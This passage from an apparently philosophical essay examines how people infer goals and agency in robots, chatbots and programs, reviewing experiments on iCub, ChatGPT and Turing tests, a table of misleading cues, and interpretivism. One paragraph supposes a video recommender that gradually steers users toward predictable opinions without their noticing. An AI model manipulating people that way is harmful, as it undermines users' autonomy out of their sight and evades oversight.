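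This is good evidence that people choose fairly sensibly between possible goals. It doesn't show that they are good at telling whether something has a goal, because the model assumes it does. The model would still give B a probability of 88 percent for a leaf in the wind that might go up half the time. Orseau and colleagues include the possibility that the thing is a mere device, but their answer depends on the observer's prior assumptions.

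To use the model, the observer must also know how much effort different actions take the agent. People can estimate this for other people, but they may get it wrong for AI. If a human programmer read the same file forty times in an hour, we would think she was confused or very worried about something in it. For the accounting program, rereading the file may take almost no effort, so the fortieth reading is much weaker evidence of what it is trying to do.

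### Robots and chatbots

Serena Marchesi and colleagues asked in 2019 whether people take the intentional stance toward a humanoid robot. They gave 106 people a questionnaire with 34 short picture stories about iCub, a robot about the size of a small child. For each story, participants moved a slider between a mechanical explanation (for example, iCub had lost its balance) and a mental one (it was trying to peek at an opponent's cards). On a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental), the average was about 41. People leaned toward mechanical explanations but often accepted mental ones. Participants didn't have to predict anything, though, so the score may reflect which explanation sounded more natural rather than which one they would have relied on.

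People can converse with language models, which they couldn't do with the pictures of iCub. In a 2024 survey by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two thirds of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT had at least some capacity for conscious experience, and those who used it more were more likely to think so. A year later, with Jonathan Birch, they asked 410 people to rate a language model's mental capacities and then let them revise their own decisions after seeing its advice. People who thought the model more intelligent followed its advice more, while those who credited it with more experience, such as emotions, tended to follow it less. People evidently distinguish the ability to reason or plan from the ability to feel, so a survey about consciousness is a poor measure of how many people see agency.

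The way a model talks can change how people judge it, even when the model stays the same. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a young person familiar with internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Without that persona, they picked it 36 percent of the time. Judges even picked ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time. They were judging whether something was human, not whether it had goals, but the large effect of one set of instructions is a reason to be wary of inferring goals from a humanlike manner.

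That manner can also develop over a conversation. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the humanlike behavior they looked for in language models, such as expressing empathy, appeared only after several exchanges. In a study with 1,101 people, they confirmed that such behavior predicts how humanlike users find a chatbot.

### Which cues to trust in AI systems

For an AI system, the movement cues have rough equivalents, which differ in how easily something without a goal can produce them:

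| What an observer notices | What can produce it without a goal |
| --- | --- |
| The program starts work without a prompt | A timer |
| It repairs the fault in very few steps | A stored solution to a common fault |
| It replies promptly and to the point | A short list of rules, as in ELIZA |
| It reaches the same result when someone blocks its usual route | A list of alternative routes, if it covers the block |
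| It writes "I want to fix this" | Training on text in which people write such things |
| It has a name, a voice or a face | A designer's choice |

Reaching the same end by a new route is the best of these cues, because it is close to what a goal is under the feedback and counterfactual theories. It is also the hardest to produce without a goal, since a system that only follows a list of alternative routes fails when it meets an obstacle the list doesn't cover. Efficiency is useful evidence when the situation is new and the observer knows what the system can do. Fluent speech and first-person language are mostly evidence of what a system learned from. They still have some value as evidence of goals, because a plan that a program writes down may guide what it does next, but an observer has to check whether it does.

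In people these cues usually occur together. Someone who speaks fluently about repairing software can usually try another approach when the first fails, so it is reasonable to infer one ability from the other. Biro and colleagues think that infants learn such associations in their first year, and point out that appearance lets us predict what something will do before it has done anything. They also note that appearance can mislead, as when what looks like a twig runs off and hides in a hole. We change our minds about the twig as soon as it moves, but a chatbot that only talks may never do anything that would correct a mistaken first impression.

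People can also overlook goal-directed systems that have none of the familiar cues. A video recommender has no face and never states a goal. If it gradually steers people toward opinions that make their clicks easier to predict, the pattern may be visible only in the records of millions of users, because each user sees only a few suggestions at a time. The indirect wolf was similarly hard to spot among the other shapes. A bacterium also has no face and is too small to see, but it keeps changing course as the sugar around it changes.

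An engineer could reduce both kinds of error. She could remove the first-person remarks from the accounting program's log before asking colleagues what it was trying to do. She could also give some of them a log with its steps shuffled, as a counterpart to Heider and Simmel's reversed film. If colleagues find as clear a purpose in the shuffled log and agree about it as much, their reading of the real log is weak evidence that the program has that purpose. If they agree only about the real log, she can ask them to predict what the program will do when she removes a permission.

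### Real observers and the ideal interpreter

None of these mistakes refutes interpretivism, because the people who made them were not ideal interpreters. Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl, while Heider and Simmel's viewers saw only a few minutes of film. If a viewer's interpretation of the triangle predicts the next scene, an interpretivist can say that the viewer has partly worked out what the film's makers were doing, just as someone who interprets Block's machine partly works out what the programmers who wrote its replies were doing. The experiments are more of a problem for anyone who treats a widespread impression as the ideal interpreter's verdict. They would be irrelevant only if agency were a matter of social attribution, as Timaite and Castelle hold.

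The ideal interpreter, however, still relies on assumptions about rationality that real interpreters share, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The experiments with infants indicate that people assume by the age of one that agents take efficient routes. This assumption works well for animals and people because we know from experience what they can do and how much effort it takes. To apply it to the accounting program, even an ideal interpreter would need to know what the program can detect, what it remembers and how much computation each step takes. An observer who assumes the program is like her in these respects may see a purpose in what is only a habit that takes little work, or a pointless detour where the program is avoiding an obstacle she doesn't know about.
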